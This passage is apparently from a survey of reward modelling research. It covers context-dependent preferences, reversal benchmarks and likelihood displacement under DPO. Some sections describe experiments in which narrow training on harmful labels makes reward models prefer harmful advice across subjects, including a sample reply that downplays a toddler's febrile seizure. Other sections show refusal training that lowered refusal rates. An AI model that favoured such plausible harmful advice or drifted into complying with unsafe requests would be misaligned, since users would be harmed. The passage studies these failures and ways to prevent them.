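People's preferences also differ within a single source. In Community Alignment, replies written in paragraphs instead of bullet points did worse than replies with any other feature. But with a separate weight estimated for each annotator, about 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Learning this one weight from up to 16 of an annotator's conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

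The clearest sign that prompts matter comes from Community Alignment, where emphasising sustainability lowers a reply's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. The feature's large negative weight therefore probably reflects those prompts more than the annotators' views on the environment.

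All of these effects are correlations. In LMArena, for example, the response competing with a refusal often contains the unsafe material the user requested, so voters may be rewarding that material more than they are penalising the refusal. A reward model can learn the correlation whichever explanation is correct.

Movva and colleagues' predictions of the labels didn't improve when they embedded each reply together with its prompt. They suggest that replies often reveal what the prompt asked for. For instance, a reader can infer the user's budget from a reply that opens with "For a trip to Rome under $1000". The result therefore may not mean that prompts hardly matter.

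The method may also have hidden the effect of the prompt. As in a reward model, subtracting the embeddings leaves only the prompt's interactions with the replies, and a general-purpose text encoder may represent few of the interactions that are relevant to preferences. So the result is weak evidence about what people want.

### Rewards that differ between prompts in one dataset

Comparing prompts within a single dataset avoids some of these problems. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this for Dolci, an open preference dataset. They used a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to record which features were active in each prompt, and how much more active each feature was in the preferred reply than in the rejected one. They then grouped features that tend to occur together into clusters. For prompt cluster k and response cluster m,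 they calculated

Δₖₘ = (average of preferred minus rejected activity in m, for prompts that strongly express k) − (the same average for all other prompts)

This is useful for interpreting refusals. If preferred replies contain more refusals on average, a model trained on the dataset may learn to refuse only dangerous requests, or it may learn to refuse harmless ones too. The average is the same in both cases, but the first would have a large Δ for dangerous prompts and the second would not.

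A positive Δ doesn't mean that annotators reward a feature under those prompts. If the average difference is −0.1 inside the cluster and −0.3 elsewhere, Δ is +0.2, although the feature counts against a reply in both places. Bhalla and colleagues sensibly subtract the outside average, since preferred replies may activate more features simply because they are longer. But to find a reversal, a researcher has to check the sign of each average separately.

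They also ran the analysis in the other direction, starting from a response feature and looking for the parts of the dataset where people preferred or rejected replies with that feature. For this, they grouped the pairs by the topics of both replies together and ignored which reply people had preferred, because otherwise the groups would already have reflected those preferences.

To test these predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its replies before and after training. The analysis that started from response features predicted the changes very well (R² = 0.9). The analysis that started from prompts did less well (R² = 0.58), perhaps because many prompt clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data.

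Several predicted changes were specific to certain prompts. After training, the model was more likely to accept the user's premises in speculative physics and to add links on sensitive topics. Its overall safety score also fell, as the researchers had predicted from pairs where the preferred reply complied with an unsafe request.

This suggests training can teach a model lessons that depend on the prompt, but some of the correlation may come from features that increased under every prompt. The test prompts also came from Dolci itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would apply the same lessons to unfamiliar prompts of the same kind.

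### Preferences that reverse with the context

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor test of whether a reward model uses the context, because the same reply is usually better whatever the context. Preference Bench supplies a criterion with every comparison, but one reward model scored 91.5% with the criterion and 89.4% without it.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal. Each context is a criterion for judging two replies, and each has a counterpart that makes the other reply better, so a model that doesn't see the criterion can do no better than chance. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and one reply argues from nutrition while the other argues from economics. The first is better if the criterion is to include nutritional facts and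 history, and the second is better if the criterion is to consider the effect on the food industry.

The dataset expresses each context either as a stated criterion, like those above, or as a scenario from which the model must infer the criterion. For example, a scenario might say that a student is writing the essay for a nutrition class. Without any context, every model scored between 49% and 52%.

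| Model | With a stated criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, a 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| UltraRM, a 13B reward model | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to rate replies | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B, prompted to rate replies | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral RM after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The first four models did 10 to 15 points worse with a scenario than with a criterion. Following an instruction about what to value is evidently easier than working out what a person in some situation would value. Training on about 34,000 comparisons, many of them reversals, almost closed this gap for Mistral RM.

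Pitis and colleagues separate these two abilities with an inequality. Let Δ(c) be the true margin between two replies in context c, and Δ̂(c) the model's estimate of it. If the model assumes context ĉ when the true context is c, then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context. The second is the error added by using the wrong context. Suppose a doctor should prefer a technical reply by a margin of 1. If the model estimates 0.8 for doctors and −0.5 for patients, and treats the user as a patient, its error is 1.5. Only 0.2 of that comes from the model's estimate for doctors being wrong. In a case like this, including the user's role in the model's input would help far more than collecting more comparisons from doctors.

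The high scores may overstate how flexible these models were. GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset, and Pitis and colleagues designed it to have clear answers. In a small check, people agreed with 95% to 97% of the labels. The right reply often echoes the criterion. In the pizza example, the economics reply and its criterion both use the words "economic" and "industry". A model could do well by preferring whichever reply shares more words or topics with the context. Choosing the reply whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the criterion would be a useful baseline.

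A second experiment used a criterion that no reply could echo. The researchers told models that they wanted bad examples and that poor replies should get higher ratings. Mistral RM normally agreed with 77.6% of people's choices in a sample from Chatbot Arena, so a complete reversal would have lowered its agreement to 22.4%. It fell only to 64.8%. The version trained on reversals came closer, at 51.8%, but still didn't reverse most of its preferences. On Preference Bench, the same instruction lowered that version's agreement from 91.3% to 29.3%, much closer to a full reversal.

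Reward models may therefore adjust the balance between good qualities more easily than they stop rewarding quality altogether. A developer might want this, since a reward model that favoured bad replies on request would be easy to misuse. But the result is discouraging as a test of whether a model uses its context.

A description of the user can also serve as the context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as each user would. The trained model agreed with 52.8% of these labels without a profile and 80.3% with one. When GPT-4 Turbo guessed the profile from 32 of the user's choices, agreement was still 76.2%. This suggests that text can supply some of the information a reward model needs when preferences conflict because users differ, not because prompts do. But GPT-4 Turbo simulated all five users, and real people may be less consistent.

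### Whether reward models read the prompt

All of the models in those tests date from 2024 or earlier. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reward models give too little weight to the prompt. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, where the prompt is often a conversation of several turns, and removed increasing amounts of the conversation, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.9% with half of it removed, and 68.5% with 90% removed. They concluded that the model had learned to score replies mostly independently of the prompt.

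The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the model could do without most of the early conversation but did use the end. The last tenth of a conversation often contains the user's latest question, and Dou and colleagues found that relevant information tends to come near the end. When they removed 97% of the conversation, accuracy fell to 61.8%. The reversal rate would be a better measure than accuracy of how much the removed text mattered.

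Their second piece of evidence is the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They measured attention from the final token, whose hidden state is the input to the scalar head. In the last layers they show, about 20% of the attention went to the conversation and another 20% to the reply. The remaining 60% went to two markers, one at the start of the text and one between the conversation and the reply.

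These numbers don't show that the model neglects the prompt in favour of the reply. In most layers, the conversation as a whole received at least as much attention as the reply, though a long conversation would receive less per token. Attention to the marker between the two may also be an indirect way of using information from the prompt, because the marker comes after the conversation and its hidden state can contain a summary of what the user said.

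Dou and colleagues also edited some prompts by hand so that a good reply no longer fitted. In one case, the reply's reward rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95. But rewards can't be compared across prompts, because only differences between replies to the same prompt are meaningful. A fairer test would add a second reply that suits the edited prompt and check whether the model scores it higher than the original reply.

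The proposed remedy, AttnRM, uses a language model to identify the parts of the prompt that are relevant to judging the reply. It then adds two terms to the training loss. One rewards the reward model for attending to those parts, and the other penalises it for concentrating on a few tokens within them. The table compares AttnRM's accuracy with that of a standard reward model on datasets that neither was trained on.

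| Test data | Standard reward model | AttnRM |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 60.2% | 62.6% |
| SHP (Reddit) | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| Average | 58.8% | 60.7% |

The gains are consistent but small, about 2 points. They were larger when Dou and colleagues used the reward models to train chatbots. For summaries, the chatbot trained with AttnRM won 62% of comparisons and lost 29%. For helpful dialogue it won 38% and lost 22%, with the rest tied. A larger gain for summaries makes sense, because judging a summary requires reading the original. All the experiments used one 8B base model, and none of the test sets includes cases where changing the prompt reverses which response is preferred. The results therefore show that AttnRM is somewhat more accurate, but not whether its feature weights depend more on the prompt.

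In *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) attribute reward models' neglect of prompts partly to architecture. Most reward models process text from left to right, so they encode the prompt before the reply and can't revise that encoding to emphasize the details that the reply makes relevant.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, attribute reward models' neglect of the prompt to the training data. In many preference pairs, the quality of the replies hardly depends on the prompt, which encourages a model to ignore it. Suppose that in 90% of pairs one reply is better under any prompt, and in the other 10% the better reply depends on the prompt. A model that ignores the prompt can get all of the first group and half of the second right, for an accuracy of 95%, which leaves only 5 percentage points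 to gain from learning how prompts and replies interact.

Liu and colleagues add a term to the loss that increases the mutual information between the prompt and the reward for a given reply, which measures how much one can learn about the prompt from the reward. They report better accuracy and better chatbots. But high mutual information doesn't guarantee that preferences depend on the prompt. A model could raise it by adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt, which would leave every preference unchanged. Checking whether preferences reverse when the prompt changes would again be the more direct test.

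### Matching the style to the request

Zhou and Li's 2026 benchmark provides such a test for newer reward models. Each of its 1,097 cases has four replies, each matched with a prompt that suits it. Language models wrote the replies in styles that vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each of these dimensions has five levels, and any two replies in a case differ by at least eight levels in total.

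Language models also wrote the prompts, which describe a situation without naming the style directly. In one case, the replies all explain what armed robbery is. A lawyer drafting documents should get the terse, formal definition, while someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers should get the long, chatty explanation. These prompts resemble the scenarios in Reasonable Preference Reversal, but the replies differ mainly in style, so matching topics helps less.

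The table gives the share of pairwise comparisons that a model got right, and how often it ranked the best of the four replies first.

| Model | Pairwise | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar head | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four replies | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, scalar head | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, implicit reward | 55.4% | 31.1% |
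| RM-Mistral-7B, scalar head | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Any model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% |

The paper's summary lists 49.27% as the best reward model's best-of-four score. In the full results, that is the score of Qwen3-235B, a general language model that Zhou and Li prompted to act as a judge. The best trained reward model, from the Skywork series, scored almost the same (49.16%) with a network about 30 times smaller.

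The pairwise scores also reveal something about how often preferences reverse. Each pair of replies appears under both replies' prompts, and the right answer is different each time. Let p be the share of pairs for which the model is right under both prompts, and q the share for which it is wrong under both. In the remaining pairs it prefers the same reply each time, so it is right once. Then

accuracy = p + (1 − p − q)/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

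For the Skywork model, p − q is 0.40. If it never reversed a preference in the wrong direction, it reversed 40% of pairs correctly and kept a fixed preference in the other 60%. If it made some wrong reversals, the share of pairs it reversed correctly is higher, up to 70%. Some wrong reversals are likely, because paraphrasing alone often changed its rankings. RM-Mistral-7B scored almost exactly what a model that ignored the prompt would score.

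The two Tulu models are versions of the same language model. By the same formula, correct reversals exceed wrong ones by 25 points for the version with a scalar head and by 11 points for the DPO version. This may be partly because the implicit reward depends more closely on exact tokens, as Razin and colleagues described, but differences in training data could also contribute.

Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test cases. Language models wrote the replies and the prompts, and other language models checked that each prompt favoured its intended reply. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the cases by hand, but they don't report how often people choose the intended reply, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The scalar-head models they tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger ones might do better, although the similar scores of the Skywork model and Qwen3-235B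 suggest that size alone may not help much.

The scores vary with the subject. The Skywork model was right in about 73% of comparisons for chat and safety, 68% for writing and 66% for mathematics and code. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematics and code score lowest because their solutions leave less room for differences in style. They don't break the results down by style dimension, which would show which feature weights respond to the prompt. For instance, a breakdown could reveal a model that scores long replies higher regardless of the prompt, because it would fail mostly when the user wants a short one.

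## What goes wrong when preference training generalises along the wrong features?

A preference label shows which reply is better but not why, so training can reinforce the wrong features. Training may then change the model's behaviour on subjects the data never covered, make the preferred reply itself less likely, or fail to carry over to reworded replies.

### Harmful advice in one subject

Training a language model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in many other situations. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. Puri and Prakash looked for the same effect in reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026).

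Puri and Prakash started with two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B version is the reward model that did best on Zhou and Li's benchmark. Both had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. Puri and Prakash trained each on only 1,000 more, all about medicine or all about finance, with the harmful reply labelled as the preferred one.

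The harmful replies sound reasonable. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The good reply advises having a doctor see the child that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital. The two replies in each training pair were similar in length and hedging, which made them harder to tell apart by style. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs, so a model couldn't succeed on the test just by recognising the habits of the model that wrote its training data.

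As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies were sound, labelling the politer one as preferred. The table shows how often each version of the Llama-based model scored the harmful reply higher.

| Subject of the test pairs | Original | Politeness training | Medical harm training | Financial harm training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0% | 9% | 86% | 98% |
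| Finance | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Law | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 0% | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Computer security | 0% | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| All | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

In the seven subjects outside the training data, the model preferred the harmful reply 86.0% of the time after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The Qwen-based model gave similar results. The paper gives the overall figure for financial training as 97.6% in one table and 95.5% in two others. The 97.6% figure is correct, because the rows for the eight subjects add up to 780 of 799 pairs.

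Overlapping difference vectors probably explain part of the spread from medicine to the other subjects. In all eight subjects, the original model scored the sound reply 31 to 44 points higher on average. Because the head's length is almost exactly 1, the difference vectors extend an average of 31 to 44 units along it, roughly half their typical length. An update that reverses this component for medicine will tend to reverse it for the other subjects too. The updates are also large at first, because the model initially gives each new label a probability near zero. Measuring the overlap between subjects would test this explanation directly.

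A narrower lesson may have been possible. Puri and Prakash cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a language model could learn to give bad advice in one subject only. But giving bad advice across subjects fitted the training data better for the same size of change to the weights.

The harmful preferences spread only partially. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training. Both scores are still higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9, so someone choosing a reward model by overall score could easily pick a harmful one. The safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 89.8 and 85.3 respectively, but the models still chose the safe reply in most cases.

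Transfer was also weaker on 800 pairs built around eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful reply in 16.9% of these pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. The rates were 69% and 90% for a question about a husband, but 0% and 3% for one about historical figures. The husband question is much closer to a request for personal advice, so the models seem to have learned to favour plausible bad advice rather than harm in general.

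The evidence comes from a single preprint, and nearly every configuration was run only once. The same developer made both reward models, and language models wrote all the pairs from similar instructions. Puri and Prakash didn't train a chatbot with the altered reward models, so nobody knows how much of the preference for harm a chatbot trained with them would pick up.

### Nearly identical replies, opposite preferences

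Politeness training is a useful comparison because it changed the hidden states in much the same way as the harmful training. The table shows the average angle between the hidden states of sound and harmful replies at the token the scalar head reads. The average rewards can be calculated from the published lengths of the hidden states and their angles to the head.

| Version of the Llama-based model | Angle between sound and harmful replies | Cosine | Average reward, sound | Average reward, harmful |
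|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6° | 0.886 | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness training | 4.0° | 0.998 | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Medical harm training | 3.5° | 0.998 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Financial harm training | 4.0° | 0.998 | −0.8 | 2.8 |

All three trained versions have the same cosine to three decimal places, but the politeness version usually prefers the sound reply, while the other two prefer the harmful one. Cosine similarity can't reveal this difference because swapping the two hidden states reverses the margin but leaves the cosine unchanged.

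The size of the measured change also depends on the choice of token. When Puri and Prakash averaged the hidden states over the whole reply, the angle fell only from 28.9 degrees to between 22 and 24, so a researcher who looked only at these averages would miss most of the change.

The hidden states for sound and harmful replies converged before the model's preferences reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap between the two kinds of reply in their angle to the scalar head had shrunk by about 70%, but the model still scored the harmful reply higher in only 8% of pairs with medical training and 3% with financial training. The head itself turned by less than half a degree during training, so almost all of the change came from the layers below it.

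Puri and Prakash conclude that narrow training brings the two kinds of reply together whatever it teaches, and that harmful labels then reverse their order. Their training setup suggests another possible cause for the first part. It included a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, with a coefficient of 0.01. In its usual form, the penalty for a pair is

0.01 × (r₁ + r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two replies. If two sound replies each score 30, as sound replies did on average in the test, the penalty is 36. The preference loss for two equal scores is only 0.69. Training would then mostly push the rewards of sound replies down towards zero, and so towards those of harmful ones. This fits the politeness version, where the average reward of a sound reply fell from 30.1 to 0.1. Repeating the experiment without the penalty would show whether narrow training is enough to bring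 the replies together.

Politeness training also raised the share of harmful choices from 0% to 9.5%. When Puri and Prakash updated all the weights instead of a small added set, the share rose to 19.4%. The politer replies were less specific and 29% longer, and they contained 37% more hedging words. The harmful replies in the test also contained more hedging than the sound ones. After politeness training, the correlation between the model's margins and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The model may therefore have learned to reward hedging along with politeness, which would have raised the scores of some harmful replies.

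### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

Training a language model with DPO can make the preferred reply less likely and shift probability to replies that weren't part of the comparison. DPO only requires the preferred reply to become more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose their probabilities start at 0.5 and 0.3 and end at 0.2 and 0.01. The preferred reply goes from 1.7 times as likely as the rejected one to 20 times as likely, so the margin has grown. But it has lost more than half its probability, and the total probability of all replies other than these two has risen from 0.2 to 0.79. A reward model with a scalar head can't fail this way because its scores, unlike the probabilities of replies, don't have to add up to 1.

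In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the preferred reply's probability. It is harmless if the probability goes to replies that are just as good. To find out where the probability goes, they trained models on one prompt at a time, each asking for a one-word reply that agreed or disagreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred reply's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

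| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

When the two words had opposite meanings, as with "Yes" and "No", the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite of the preferred one.

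A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's output layer has a vector for each word, with one number for denial and one for mildness:

- No = (2, 1)
- Never = (2.5, −1)
- Yes = (−2, 1)

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, (−0.5, 2). Both words express denial, so most of the denial cancels in the subtraction and the direction mainly represents mildness. Its inner products with the word vectors are 1 for "No", −3.25 for "Never" and 3 for "Yes", so "Yes" gains the most.

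A word's probability rises only if its score rises by more than the average rise across all words, weighted by their probabilities. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the average rise is 1.175. The score of "No" rises by 1, so "No" becomes less likely. This example leaves out changes to the word vectors, which favour "No".

### Measuring which pairs interfere

For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. A language model predicts each token of a reply from a hidden state. Let S⁺ be the sum of these hidden states for the preferred reply, and S⁻ the sum for the rejected one. Then

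CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

A higher CHES score means that training on the pair is more likely to lower the preferred reply's probability. The formula can be written as −S⁺ · (S⁺ − S⁻), which contains the difference vector S⁺ − S⁻. In a reward model with a scalar head, one step on a pair changes the preferred reply's own score in proportion to h⁺ · (h⁺ − h⁻), the same expression with the opposite sign. A high CHES score therefore means that a step along the difference between the replies raises the preferred reply's score only slightly, or even lowers it.

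In the following examples, S⁺ is (2, 1), so its squared length is 5.

| S⁻ | S⁺ · S⁻ | CHES | Cosine of S⁺ and S⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.98 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −4 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| (4, 2) | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The first pair scores higher than the second because its replies are more alike, so it has a greater risk of displacement. The last two rows have the same cosine but very different scores, because CHES also depends on the lengths of the vectors. Since S⁺ and S⁻ are sums over tokens, a longer rejected reply usually raises the score.

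The derivation simplifies heavily by treating hidden states as numbers that training can change freely and by replacing coefficients that depend on the tokens with 1. Razin and colleagues therefore tested CHES on real preference data. They ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. In all three models tested, training on higher-scoring groups lowered the log probability of the preferred replies more. Training on the lowest-scoring group raised that probability.

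Two simpler measures of similarity failed to predict displacement. One was edit distance, the amount of rewriting needed to turn one reply into the other, and the other was the inner product of the replies' final hidden states, which a scalar head would read. However, the rejected reply was often longer in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. Length difference might therefore explain part of the score's success, so ranking pairs by it would be a useful baseline.

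### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Likelihood displacement can make a model less safe even if every label favours safety. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each generate two replies per unsafe prompt. They labelled refusals as better than replies that complied, and used a reward model to choose when both replies were of the same type. They then trained each chat model on its own pairs with DPO.

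Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. No competing goal, such as helpfulness, could account for the drop.

The cause was probably the choice of pairs. The models already refused most unsafe requests, so both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In those pairs the refusal largely cancels out, as denial did with "No" and "Never", and the label mostly reflects some other difference. The refusal rate fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs in which both replies complied.

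They tried three remedies:

- **Removing similar pairs.** They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. The refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more brought the problem back.
- **Adding an imitation term.** The extra term in the loss directly rewards a high probability for the preferred reply. It prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.
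- **Using other replies.** They trained on replies from a range of models, which people had labelled. The preferred replies became more likely, and the refusal rate didn't drop.

The pairs left after filtering mostly contain one refusal and one reply that complies. A developer with refusal labels could find such pairs without computing hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show that CHES is better than selecting pairs by those labels. CHES would be more useful for data where the replies don't fall into two obvious types.

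### Later work on similar pairs

Discarding difficult pairs can waste useful information in general chat. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback and counted a pair as difficult if its two replies had similar quality ratings. They used DPO for the other pairs, then either discarded the difficult ones or trained the model to imitate their preferred replies. Imitating the replies gave a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, than discarding them did. Combining DPO with imitation also beat plain DPO on that measure, 14.4% to 9.4%. Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across three benchmarks, but in their table the Llama model does worse on Arena-Hard than with plain DPO.

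This result doesn't contradict the refusal experiment, because two replies can have similar ratings but little else in common. Displacement may also do less harm in general chat, where many replies are about as good as the preferred one and the displaced probability can go to one of them. But a model that moves away from a refusal can easily end up complying. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics, where few of the possible answers are correct and several earlier papers found that DPO can reduce accuracy.

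Another approach changes the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that one pass of DPO over a dataset of summaries greatly lowered the probability of many preferred replies. A modified loss, SquaredPO, reduced these drops. But on a general chat benchmark, it did slightly better than DPO on coding, worse on science and technical questions, and about the same elsewhere. This fits the idea that displacement is often harmless in ordinary chat.

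Similarity between replies to *different* prompts may matter too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on a single pair also raised the probability of replies that resembled the preferred one. With many pairs, updates from one pair affected related replies in other pairs, which the paper suggests could cause displacement. CHES wouldn't detect this because it compares only the two replies within a pair.

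### When the lesson depends on the wording

A reward model should give a good reply a high score however it is worded. Implicit reward models, which compute rewards from a language model's own probabilities, are often bad at this, partly because two phrasings of the same answer compete for probability.

Suppose a model replies "Yes" or "Sure" with probability 0.4 each, and "No" or "Nope" with probability 0.1 each. A small DPO step that prefers "Yes" to "No" and trains only the output layer raises the score of "Yes" by one unit and lowers that of "No" by one unit. The probability-weighted average change is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 units. Each reply's log probability changes by its own score change minus 0.3, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. The implicit rewards change in proportion to the log probabilities.

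| Reply | Change in score | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | +0.7 |
| Sure | 0 | −0.3 |
| No | −1 | −1.3 |
| Nope | 0 | −0.3 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward falls as much as that of "Nope".

The 2025 analysis by Razin and colleagues shows that, in longer replies, the competition can cause training to lower the rewards of replies that are close in meaning to the preferred one and raise the rewards of those close in meaning to the rejected one. This can happen when the similar replies share few tokens with the ones used in training. The effect is strongest when the words that differ would be likely in each other's place, as synonyms often are.

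In one experiment, two kinds of reward model, those with a scalar head and implicit ones, were trained to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a scalar head were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer reworded disagreement to reworded agreement.

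The results on realistic data are less extreme. The table shows average accuracy for reward models built from six language models.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
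| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

For models trained on chat, rewording reduced the accuracy of scalar-head models by 8.7 points and that of implicit models by 4.4. The scalar-head models remained more accurate only because they started with a larger lead. Razin and colleagues argue that the ordinary test set also tests rewording, since its replies resemble the training replies in meaning but use different words. That may be right, but the lead on that test could have other causes. The models trained on mathematics give clearer evidence, because the implicit models' accuracy fell almost to chance on a second mathematics benchmark.

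Razin and colleagues have no explanation for why implicit models do better than scalar-head models on mathematics and code after training on chat. They do rule out two other explanations for implicit models' weaknesses. The difference between the two kinds of model remained when they trained scalar-head models on the hidden states of every token instead of just the last, and when they removed the comparison with the original language model from the implicit reward.

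Developers still use implicit rewards because these rewards can score each step of a solution using labels only for the final answer. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that the model learns to score complete replies but then has to score unfinished ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that such token-by-token rewards can fit the training data well but often generalise poorly.

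Wording can also affect the ratings that models give in response to a prompt. In the robot experiments by Jeung and colleagues, two models trained specifically to rate robots changed their ratings less under paraphrase than general-purpose models did. These specialised models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, so training on the rating task seems to matter more than size. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, and Jeung and colleagues found examples of both inconsistent ratings and consistently wrong ones.

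One advantage of relying on exact words may be that harmful lessons spread less easily. When Puri and Prakash trained ordinary language models with DPO on the same 1,000 harmful pairs, the Llama model's preference for harmful replies rose from 24.8% to 66.8% with medical data and 71.2% with financial data. The Qwen model's preference rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. The corresponding reward models all went from 0% to at least 87%.

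Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models, but they didn't measure the two in equivalent ways. They judged each language model by which reply had the higher average log probability per token, which partly reflects the probabilities the model assigned before preference training. The implicit reward subtracts those original log probabilities. Training could therefore have moved nearly every pair towards the harmful reply without changing which reply was more likely. Scoring the same pairs with the implicit reward would give a fairer comparison.

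## Can reward models be trained to weight features by context?

Researchers can train reward models to weight features by context, but this requires information that ordinary preference pairs leave out, such as a stated criterion or some comparisons from the user concerned. The simplest method, used by Pitis and colleagues, keeps the usual model and adds preference reversals to its training data. Other methods also change the model's design, and they differ in what they keep fixed.

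| Approach | What stays fixed | What varies | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn similarity before reward | The embedding | A separate reward for each preference | Similarity judgements, then preference pairs for each reward |
| Calibrate each feature | The weights in the reward | The value of each feature, with the context | Named features, and comparisons about one feature at a time |
| Mix several rewards | A set of scalar heads | The share each head gets, with the prompt and stated context | Ordinary preference pairs, plus some with the context stated |
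| Fit weights to each person | A set of learned features | The weights, with the person | Preference pairs that record who judged them, plus some from each new user |

### Learning similarity before reward

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early approach from robotics, gives the example of a robot that carries coffee to a table. On some days it should hold a favourite mug close to the table, in case the mug slips. On others, steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's vision, so it should stay well above the table. The preference reverses, but height matters in both cases. A robot that already represents height well should need fewer comparisons to learn either preference.

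To build such an embedding, people watch three robot movements and pick the two that are most alike. Let d(A, B) be the squared distance between the embeddings of A and B. If someone picks A and B and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

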